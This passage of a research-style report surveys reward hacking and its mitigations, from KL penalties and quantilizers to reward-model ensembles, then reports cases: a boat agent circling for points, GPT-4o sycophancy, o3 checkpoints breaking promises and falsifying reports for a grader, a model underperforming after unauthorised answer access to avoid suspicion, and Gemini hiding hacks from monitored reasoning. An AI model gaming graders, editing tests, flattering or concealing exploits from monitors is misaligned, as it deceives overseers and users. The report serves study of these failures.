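Later experiments were more favourable to the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training models of three sizes to follow instructions, with early stopping in every run. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, beat the reference answers 44.2% of the time with early stopping alone and 52.8% of the time with a KL penalty added. The two smaller models also did better with the penalty. The same AI model supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so this comparison would not reveal flaws in that model's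 judgement. But it does suggest that adding a penalty can sometimes produce a better policy than early stopping alone.

### Unlimited reward at almost no KL cost

*Catastrophic Goodhart* describes a weakness that no choice of β removes. If rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy almost always behaves like the reference policy, but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward.

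Suppose the chance that a reward exceeds t is 1/t², for t of at least 1. Rewards above a million then have a probability of one in a trillion. Take a policy that produces them 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its KL divergence is

0.01 · log(0.01/10⁻¹²) + 0.99 · log 0.99 ≈ 0.23 − 0.01 = 0.22 nats

This small change adds at least 10,000 to the average reward. An even smaller change produces the same gain if the policy gets larger rewards but gets them less often.

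| Rewards the policy aims for | How often it gets them | KL divergence in nats | Gain in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above a million | 1 in 100 | 0.22 | At least 10,000 |
| Above 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0027 | At least 10,000 |
| Above 10 billion | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | At least 10,000 |

With a light-tailed reward, the same strategy requires a much larger KL divergence. If the chance of the reward exceeding t fell as e^−t, getting rewards above a million 1% of the time would require about 10,000 nats. If the reward were normally distributed with variance 1, a KL divergence of 0.22 nats could raise the average reward by at most 0.66.

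*Catastrophic Goodhart* extends the result from distributions of rewards to language models, which write an answer one token at a time and receive a reward based only on the finished text. If true value is light-tailed, a policy whose KL divergence approaches zero cannot achieve noticeably more true value than the reference policy, so the huge reward must come from errors in the reward. In the last row of the table, the policy behaves like the reference policy on all but one answer in a million, so its true value barely changes unless those rare answers are extremely good or bad.

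The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. When the penalty has a fixed weight, *Catastrophic Goodhart* considers it more likely that reward and KL divergence will both keep growing, in which case true value might grow too. The danger is greater when developers cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting β to hold it near a target. A policy can then change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme the exploits are. If exploits already supply most of the reward, making them rarer would reduce reward a lot, while making ordinary answers worse would reduce it only a little. A policy at its KL limit would therefore get more reward by letting its ordinary answers get worse and using the KL divergence this frees up for more extreme exploits.

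Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents unlimited gains. If rewards lie between 0 and B, training with the KL penalty can make an output at most e^(B/β) times as likely as before. This factor can still be large. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, it is about 22,000. A limit can also remove information that matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of an agent that trades shares. If developers cap its rewards, it gets the same reward for any loss beyond the cap, however large.

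### The guarantee for light-tailed errors

The KL penalty works much better when true value V and error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that the average V of the best policy then grows without limit as β approaches zero. The best policy weights the probability of each output by exp((V + X)/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so value and error are reweighted separately. If both are normally distributed with variance 1, each average rises by 1/β. With β = 0.5, true value rises by 2 and the proxy by 4, with a KL divergence of 4 nats.

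This guarantee needs independence as well as light tails. In the first example, no exploit scores more than 10 points above an ordinary answer, so the errors are bounded and therefore light-tailed. But if the exploits are worthless and ordinary answers are useful, lowering β from 2 to 0.5 replaces almost every useful answer with a worthless one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* acknowledges that independence probably fails in practice and reports that obvious ways to weaken the assumption make the theorem false.

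The researchers tested two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 chatbot answers with the larger one. The scores of the chatbot's answers were roughly normally distributed. One of the tests on random tokens was ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor approximation of what a language model writes.

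Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so *Catastrophic Goodhart* also searched for token sequences that the larger reward model would score highly. The best sequence found was so improbable that giving it a 1% chance would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, and this would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is strong evidence that none of the sequences found would greatly increase reward with little KL divergence, but there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the search covered very few of them. The paper concludes that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect human feedback has worked.

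### Penalising unfamiliar situations

The KL penalty usually compares the choices two policies would make in the same situation. For an agent that makes many choices in a row, small differences can add up. Suppose the reference policy gives a diabetic patient the smaller of two insulin doses half the time, and a new policy does so 60% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.02 nats per decision. But over 1,000 decisions the new policy gives about 600 small doses, a number the reference policy would reach less than once in a billion runs of the same length. The patient's blood glucose could reach levels the reference policy almost never produces, where the proxy may be badly wrong.

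*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a penalty based on how often the agent visits each combination of situation and action, and replaces KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence (χ²). KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each outcome has become, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. χ² therefore rises much faster when a policy does more of what the reference policy rarely does. In the example with rewards above a million, a change with a KL divergence of 0.22 nats has a χ² of about 100 million.

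Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and the true reward have some positive correlation ρ over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. They prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) · (gain in proxy − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²)

with each gain measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. To derive this, divide the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder. Moving to new situations can raise the average of the remainder by at most √χ² of its standard deviations. Any gain in the proxy beyond what the remainder could supply must come from the true reward.

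For example, let ρ be 0.8 and let the proxy rise by 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 0.25, true reward must have risen by at least 0.25 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the lower bound is −0.125, so true reward may have fallen. Unlike the light-tailed guarantee, this result holds even if value and error are not independent, but it requires finite variance, so the most extreme heavy-tailed rewards remain a problem.

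Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on a chatbot, a simple game in which a robot waters tomatoes, and three simulations from Pan and colleagues' study of flawed proxies. Higher true reward is better in every row.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
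| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

All the penalties prevented the worst outcomes, and the new penalty improved most on the usual one in the glucose simulation and the tomato game. The chatbot writes one answer and stops, so situations play no part and the penalties differ only in whether they use KL or χ². Laidlaw and colleagues expect situations to matter more as language models hold long conversations and use tools.

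The table reports results for each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward. Developers who have only the proxy could not choose the strength this way. They would also have to estimate ρ and train another network to estimate how unusual each situation is. In the pandemic simulation, an agent trained directly on true reward scored −2.65, so even the best penalty achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

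### Quantilizers and the limit on hidden costs

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit on optimisation. Her *quantilizer* ranks the actions in a familiar distribution, such as the actions a person might take, and chooses at random from the top few per cent. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes this as a compromise between imitating a person and maximising a goal.

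A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% of actions makes no action more than 10 times as likely as it was in the familiar distribution. If the actions cause hidden harm, the expected harm is therefore at most 10 times as high as it was in that distribution. For the top 1%, it is at most 100 times as high. These limits hold however inaccurate the proxy is, and Taylor proved that no other method that guarantees the same limit on harm gets a higher expected proxy score.

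The best fraction depends on how much harm ordinary actions do. Suppose proxy scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and ordinary actions do an average of 0.05 points of hidden harm.

| Fraction chosen from | Average proxy score | Highest possible expected hidden cost | Guaranteed net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
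| Top 1% | 2.67 | 5 | −2.33 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 50 | −46.63 |

Here the guarantee is best at around 10%. The actual harm may be much lower than the limit, which is for the case where the highest-scoring actions cause all the harm.

*When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, explains that quantilization is best only when the proxy may omit losses but not large benefits. If hidden losses were limited and hidden benefits were not, an agent could simply maximise the proxy. If both were unlimited, only exact imitation would have a guarantee. The post also explains that an agent that picks the single action with the best combination of proxy score and familiarity has no guarantee, because all the hidden loss could lie in that action. A policy trained with a KL penalty is less exposed to this because it still chooses at random, but the penalty sets no fixed limit on how much more likely an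 action can become.

A quantilizer's safety depends on how safe its familiar distribution is. If one person in 1,000 would do something disastrous, and the proxy scores that action highly, an agent choosing from the top 1% would do it up to 10% of the time. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they face the same choice repeatedly. An agent that chooses from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely as under the familiar distribution. Applying the limit to whole plans would avoid this, but the agent would then have to compare complete plans in advance.

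### Several reward models instead of one

Developers can also train several reward models and distrust scores on which the models disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. They used the lowest of the five scores as the reward, or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement.

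With best-of-n, neither method showed any over-optimisation up to n = 12,500. With reinforcement learning, both reduced over-optimisation, and a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the gold score. The benefit was larger when Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

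These results depend on the reward models making different mistakes. Each model's error has a shared part and an individual part. If the shared part has a variance of 0.25 and the individual part 0.75, averaging five models reduces the total variance from 1 to 0.4. Adding more models cannot bring it below 0.25. A penalty for disagreement does not help with the shared part, because the models agree on it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, as the group grows, the policy approaches the one that is best for the models' shared, biased reward.

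In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much reward models differ. They trained five base models of each size from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each base model for each task. The 25 reward models for a given size and task were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models from different base models chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Groups of reward models from different base models worked better than groups that shared one, but took far more compute to train.

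Even the more varied groups of reward models shared flaws. Summaries became too short when Eisenstein and colleagues trained models for factual accuracy, and too long when they trained for overall quality. Models trained to be helpful overused set answer formats. The reward models had learned these preferences from the same data, so using different random seeds did not remove them.

### Three methods from 2026

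The KL penalty limits every large change to the model, including improvements. Recent methods aim to limit only the changes that the reward model is likely to score incorrectly.

*Gradient regularisation* penalises sharp peaks in the reward, where a slight change to the policy's parameters causes a large drop in average reward. If the true quality of an answer changes gradually as the answer changes, such a peak probably reflects an error in the proxy. For example, an AI judge might give full marks to a wrong answer only when it contains a particular pattern of brackets. The penalty is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, the list of numbers the training algorithm uses to adjust each parameter.

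In *Gradient Regularization*'s instruction-following experiment, gradient regularisation raised the 3-billion-parameter model's win rate to 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for the KL penalty. The difference was larger on school mathematics problems, where a small AI judge scored a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers. Accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without regularisation, but rose to 55.5% with the KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation.

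The method does not detect errors that are broad rather than sharp. A reward model that rewards flattery will probably score many similar flattering answers highly, so small changes in wording would not lower the reward. The researchers acknowledge that a flat but incorrect peak could even attract the policy, though they did not observe this. Their theory also assumes a simple continuous policy, which a language model is not.

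Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look at each answer separately. Many training algorithms sample several answers to a prompt and compare each score with the group's average. Training makes an answer more likely if its score is above average and less likely if it is below. The method calculates how far the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to move to put the answer on the other side of the average:

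distance to reversal = |score − average score| / distance between the answer's features and the group's average features

The features are the numbers that the last layer converts into a score. Training then multiplies the answer's effect by 1 − ε/(distance to reversal), where ε is the size of error the developers want to allow for. With ε = 0.2, an answer at a distance of 0.5 has 60% of its normal effect. At a distance of 0.1, the multiplier is −1, so training pushes the policy in the opposite direction.

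The method had the highest win rate in five of six comparisons. On summaries by a 1-billion-parameter model, it won 60% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary training with the same KL penalty. Its final gold reward was also higher than the peak that ordinary training reached before declining, so stopping ordinary training at its best point would not have matched it. But the method's gold reward still collapsed when the KL penalty was very weak. Ono and colleagues also used the gold model to choose the settings for every method.

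In their tests, a model optimised against a group of three smaller reward models, with a penalty for disagreement, won 6.1% of the time on the same task, down from 15.7% before optimisation. Larger reward models did not improve this result. Coste and colleagues' success with groups of reward models therefore does not carry over to every set-up.

*Envelope sampling* improves the AI judge before training instead of restraining the model. Developers often correct a judge by asking experts to label a sample of the current model's outputs, but this sample will probably miss rare outputs that the judge overrates. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead sample from a model already optimised against the uncorrected judge, giving extra weight to its less likely outputs. Experts label these outputs, developers use the labels to correct the judge, and training starts again from the original model.

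In one experiment, a model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and the judge rewarded complete notes. Before training, only 1.6% of the model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, such as a pulse that nobody had measured. The researchers used eight labelled notes to correct the judge. Training raised that share to 19.8% when those eight notes came from the original model, but lowered it to 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling.

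A stronger AI model rather than a physician supplied the labels in this experiment. The theory behind the method assumes that the judge is already fairly accurate, which developers usually cannot check. Envelope sampling also corrects only what the expert recognises as an error.

The methods have different guarantees, and each depends on an assumption about the proxy's errors.

| Method | What the theory guarantees | Main assumption |
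|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | True value keeps rising as the penalty weakens | Value and error are independent and light-tailed |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | A lower limit on the change in true reward | The proxy's correlation with true reward is known |
| Quantilizer | A limit on expected hidden costs | Familiar actions have low hidden costs |
| Group of reward models | Independent errors average out | The models share few errors |
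| Gradient regularisation | Sharp peaks indicate errors in the proxy | True quality changes gradually |
| Distance to reversal | Small errors in the last layer cannot reverse a trusted update | The important errors are of this kind |
| Envelope sampling | A limit on the loss from an imperfect judge | The judge is already close to the truth |

Developers cannot confirm most of these assumptions from the proxy alone. For instance, if labellers reliably prefer flattering answers, the reward models will all score those answers higher, the preference may be broad, and small errors in the last layer will not reverse it. Staying close to the reference policy would limit how much flattery increases, but would not show developers that it is a mistake.

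### Why some training recipes drop the penalty

Some developers no longer use the KL penalty. According to *Gradient Regularization*, the 2025 reports on the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models describe training without it on tasks with rule-based rewards, such as a check of the answer to a mathematics problem. Without the penalty, the model can move further from its starting point. Kimi's developers kept it to make training more stable. These examples are all from 2025, so they do not show what most developers do now.

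Dropping the penalty makes sense if the reward remains accurate for whatever outputs the policy learns to produce. That is rarely true of a reward model, but a program that compares a final number with the correct one works equally well on unfamiliar reasoning. In *Gradient Regularization*'s mathematics tests, the penalty reduced a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% when a rule checked the answers, but raised the same model's accuracy from 20.7% to 24.2% when an AI judge checked them.

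Rule-based rewards can still distort training. In another of the paper's experiments, a model trained without regularisation kept improving on the easiest mathematics questions after step 250, but its accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. Checkers for code and tool use may also have bugs, and a policy that is free to explore unfamiliar solutions can find and exploit those bugs. Whether developers can safely drop the penalty therefore depends more on the quality of the checker than on whether the task is mathematics, coding or conversation.

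### What a model gives up by staying familiar

In the first example, a penalty with β = 2 kept a one-in-a-million exploit rare. It would keep a one-in-a-million breakthrough with the same reward equally rare, because the formula contains only an output's reward and its probability under the reference policy. Developers who want the breakthrough have to lower β or raise the breakthrough's reward, and either change also makes any exploit that the reward model cannot distinguish from it more likely.

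Long solutions make this trade-off harder. If each of 1,000 tokens is, on average, half as likely under the reference policy as under the new one, the KL divergence for the whole solution is about 693 nats. Similarly, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% will find a one-in-a-million solution at most once in 10,000 attempts. MIRI accepts that avoiding extraordinary strategies reduces "both the benefits and the risks" of very capable systems. *when to use quantilization* adds that systems confined to imitating human reasoning could outperform people mainly by thinking faster, not better.

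Keeping a model close to familiar outputs limits a customer-service chatbot less, because its best answers are usually ones it could already give. It also sacrifices little when people need only a modest improvement on what an expert would do, since a good solution may lie well within the familiar range.

One way to allow more change is to reset the reference policy during training, so that the penalty measures distance from a recent version of the model. In *Gradient Regularization*'s experiments with summarisation models, resets usually produced better results than a fixed reference. But by the paper's calculations, repeated resets lead in theory to the same best policy as a weaker penalty, so ten rounds with β = 2 are equivalent to one with β = 0.2. In the first example, those ten rounds would raise the exploit's frequency from 0.015% of answers to nearly all of them.

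Fresh labels between rounds can make a larger change safer, if people can judge the new outputs. A checker may be able to confirm a strange mathematical proof line by line. But people may not know whether a new business strategy or a plan to reorganise a hospital was a good idea until long after the agent has carried it out. A penalty strong enough to rule out the dangerous plans would also rule out many of the most valuable ones, and a weak penalty would leave people relying on a proxy that nobody has tested on such plans.

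## What happens when models learn what their grader rewards

Early stopping, regularisation and groups of reward models work best when a proxy's errors behave like noise. They work less well if a model has learned a habit that graders consistently overrate, and worse still if it has learned to infer what each grader rewards, because it can then adapt to a new grader.

### The boat that never finished the race

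An early example is the boat-racing agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). People who play CoastRunners try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race and trained the agent to maximise it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

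The failure was systematic because, as DeepMind (2020) explains, the points for hitting targets changed the best policy from racing to circling. A better optimiser would therefore have circled more reliably, and testing the agent on more races with the same score would have made it look successful. Training only had to reinforce the turns that earned points, so the agent could learn to circle without any concept of a score or a grader. This fits Turner's claim that a trained system need not want reward.

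OpenAI suggested training such agents to imitate people, who nearly all try to finish the race, or having people judge the agent's behaviour. It thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. It also suggested inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games, but warned that this could fail too, because an agent that had learned from games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as unimportant even where it was dangerous.

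### How user ratings made GPT-4o flatter people

Human feedback later became a standard part of training chatbots, and it has systematic errors of its own. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how these errors affected the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

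The reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of several changes in the update, along with fresher data and better use of the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in how rewards are weighted can reverse what training encourages. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main reward but 3 points higher on user ratings. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, flattery loses 0.2 points overall, so training discourages it. If the weights change to 0.7 and 0.3, flattery gains 0.2 points and training encourages it, even though the ratings are no less accurate than before.

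OpenAI released the update despite its expert testers' doubts because trial users liked it. After two days of monitoring, the company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, then began a full rollback on Monday. It has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also decided that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block a release even when user trials look good.

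Like the boat's circling, the flattery was a consistent response to an error in the reward. OpenAI's account contains no evidence that the model reasoned about ratings, and the model may just have learned to agree with people. OpenAI was also able to spot the problem within days and reverse it. A model that thinks about how its work will be graded might be harder to correct.

### From habits to strategies

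Wang and colleagues expect reward hacking to become more strategic as models become more capable. They describe four levels:

- A model exaggerates surface features that graders like, such as length or politeness.
- It takes a shortcut to the answer and invents the reasoning.
- It exploits the biases of a particular judge.
- It interferes with the grading itself, for example by rewriting tests or logs.

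One explanation is that a reward compresses many human aims into one score, so very different behaviours can earn the same score. Training then tends to favour whichever behaviour is easiest to produce. If this happens across many tasks, a model may learn a general strategy of finding out what the grader checks and doing only that.

This is a hypothesis about how the levels are connected. A coding agent could learn to rewrite tests out of habit, without going through the earlier levels or reasoning about graders. To tell a habit from a strategy, researchers need to know how the agent would behave if it believed its grader rewarded something else.

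### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in July 2026, presents a way to measure *reward-seeking*, which it defines as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model behaves differently from a well-intentioned one only when the grader rewards something other than what the developers want, so the researchers gave models false beliefs that put the two in conflict.

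They could not simply state the grader's preference in a prompt, because capable models often recognise this as a test. In one such case, a model sided with users because it thought that graders would reward it for doing so. The researchers instead used *synthetic document finetuning*, in which a model trains on invented articles, memos and papers that treat a false claim as fact. The method has three steps:

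1. Train one copy of the model on about 9,200 documents. Half describe a grader that prefers one coding style, and half describe another party, such as users, that prefers the opposite style.
2. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use each style.

The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. They also include a second party with the opposite preference, because in early trials with documents about only one party, models often assumed that everyone else shared that party's preference. A model that adopted the grader's style might then have been trying to please users rather than the grader.

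The coding styles had no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. If *p* is how often a model uses a style when it believes the grader prefers it, and *q* is how often it does so when it believes the grader prefers the alternative, the measure is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − log(*q*/(1 − *q*))

A positive result means the model follows the grader rather than the other party. Log-odds make it possible to compare styles the model rarely used at first with styles it often used.

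Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly indicated that the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this error to the original model's preference for the grader and to weak training of the user-pleasing version.

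### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a set of fictional EU laws, and tested the copies on 14 kinds of programming task.

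On average, the models sided with the grader more as training continued. Their preferences between the other three parties changed much less, which suggests they had become more responsive to graders in particular. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks no matter what and leadership that demanded honesty, or the reverse.

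| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion multiplied a model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. In a test that tempted the models to falsify regulatory reports, the effect was again small early in training and large later.

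The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to this 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. The checkpoint became honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. When choosing between two ways of writing loops, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the test-editing version shifted by 86. In Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 points in the original to 15 in the test-editing version. The documents never mentioned editing tests. Learning one exploit apparently made the models more responsive to graders in general, although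 the effect was much smaller in Kimi.

The paper also collects signs of reward-seeking in newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic documented one case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of grading in around 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests.

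### How far the o3 results generalise

The rise in reward-seeking was observed in one training run of one model family. The tasks were mostly short, and the checkpoints had not gone through the safety training that might have changed the result. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably. If a new model shows no reward-seeking under this method, it may not be reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough.

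*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) attempted a replication on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. This was a course project, so it carries less weight than a large study, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always makes models reward-seeking.

The o3 results also don't establish that the model sought reward for its own sake. It may have sought reward to avoid modification or gain influence later, and the method counts those motives as reward-seeking too. For the standard remedies, the motive matters less than the model's ability to adapt. If developers replace a grader that favours long answers with one that favours short ones, a model that pads its answers out of habit loses reward until training removes the habit. A reward-seeking model can start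 writing short answers as soon as it learns about the change.

### Why more varied training may not remove reward-seeking

In CoinRun, moving the coin during training taught agents to pursue the coin instead of running to the right. Højmark and colleagues doubt that varying the training environments would work as well against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards earns full reward in every environment, so training does not discourage it from seeking reward.

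For a fixed amount of computation, more varied training might even favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This is one prediction of *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework that measures which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces the framework and tests it on several models and training methods.

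A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, and a strategy's odds are multiplied by 1.01 in each round where it earns reward. If there is only one environment, a trick that works there and a general strategy of satisfying the grader both have their odds multiplied by about 21,000. If the same 1,000 rounds are split evenly among 100 environments, each with its own trick, each trick earns reward in only 10 rounds, so its odds rise by about 10%. The general strategy earns reward in all 1,000 rounds, so its odds still grow about 21,000-fold.

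But doing the task as intended also works in every environment where the grader rewards it. Variety favours general strategies over narrow tricks, but does not by itself favour a dishonest general strategy over an honest one. The dishonest strategy gains its advantage in environments where the grader rewards something the developers did not intend. The calculation also assumes that a model can work out what every grader rewards, which becomes harder as the graders become more varied.

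Behaviour rewarded in training can also spread to other situations. Højmark and colleagues cite *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic, as evidence that training on obvious reward hacks makes models misbehave on unrelated prompts. One remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt presents the hack as acceptable, so that using it no longer goes against the model's instructions. This narrows the gap between what developers ask for and what they reward. Højmark and colleagues say it helps only partly, because models can still generalise in unwanted ways.

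### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Developers often detect reward hacking by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

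| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

This is an example of Goodhart's law applied to a safety measure. Before the penalty took effect, the written reasoning was a good proxy for hacking because it mentioned nearly nine in ten hacks. A model can avoid a penalty on these mentions by hacking less or by mentioning its hacks less. The second option loses less reward if the hacks still earn it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is causal Goodhart, because penalising the mentions broke their connection with hacking.

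Suppose the model began with 100 hacks and the number rose by 26% to 126, in line with the features in its solutions. The number of hacks mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from 89 to about 80. Developers who counted these mentions would have seen a 10% improvement, and those who counted hacking terms a 61% improvement, but the number of unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled from 11 to 46.

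In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, hacking terms stayed about equally common throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but not that it caused the rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway. The model also didn't have to intend to conceal anything, because training could have made reasoning without those terms more common.

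Google gave the case as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Because training has not optimised against the reasoning, developers can use it as a check, like a validation set. But the check also depends on how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark for measuring such control did not yet exist.

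### The case that most failures are minor and fixable

The more reassuring interpretation is that most failures so far have done little harm, and people noticed them and developers could correct them. The boat harmed nobody, and OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days. The o3 checkpoints were research subjects, and Google found its mistake in a small training run.

Incident data gives this view some support. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* describes Reward Hacking in the Wild, a collection of 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, mostly from 2025 and the first half of 2026. It classes 40.7% of the reports as negligible and 38.1% as minor, meaning users could recover what they lost. It classes another 17.1% as significant and 3.4%, or 121 reports, as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical.

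Reward hacking was also a small part of the total, with only 217 reports (6%) given that label. Faked metrics account for 87 reports and tampering with tests for 45, but one report can have several labels, so the three categories together cover at most a tenth of the total. Reports of overeager agents that did more than users asked were far more common, at 43%. The project does not present these figures as reassuring, as the title of its website makes clear.

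The data has serious weaknesses. The reports are unverified posts from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, and an AI model assigned the labels. The published set leaves out posts from X and any label the classifier was less than 90% confident about. The severity figures cover all misbehaviour, so they do not show how harmful the reward hacking was. Nobody knows how many agent sessions took place without a report, so the data cannot be used to calculate a rate.

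People can report only what they notice. Suppose agents take open and hidden shortcuts equally often, and users report one in 100 of the open ones but only one in 1,000 of the hidden ones. About 91% of the reports would then describe open shortcuts. So we cannot tell from a database of reports whether most failures are visible.

Established databases can also misclassify well-documented cases. The AI Incident Database lists the timing of the boat-racing agent case as "post-deployment", although OpenAI was using the game in an internal benchmark.

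There is better evidence that training can correct some problems. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic scenarios. In the open model GPT-OSS-20B, these traits also improved in areas the training had not covered. The model did better on separate alignment tests and was harder to push into bad behaviour with a harmful persona. The gains were much smaller in two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect their training data was not good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

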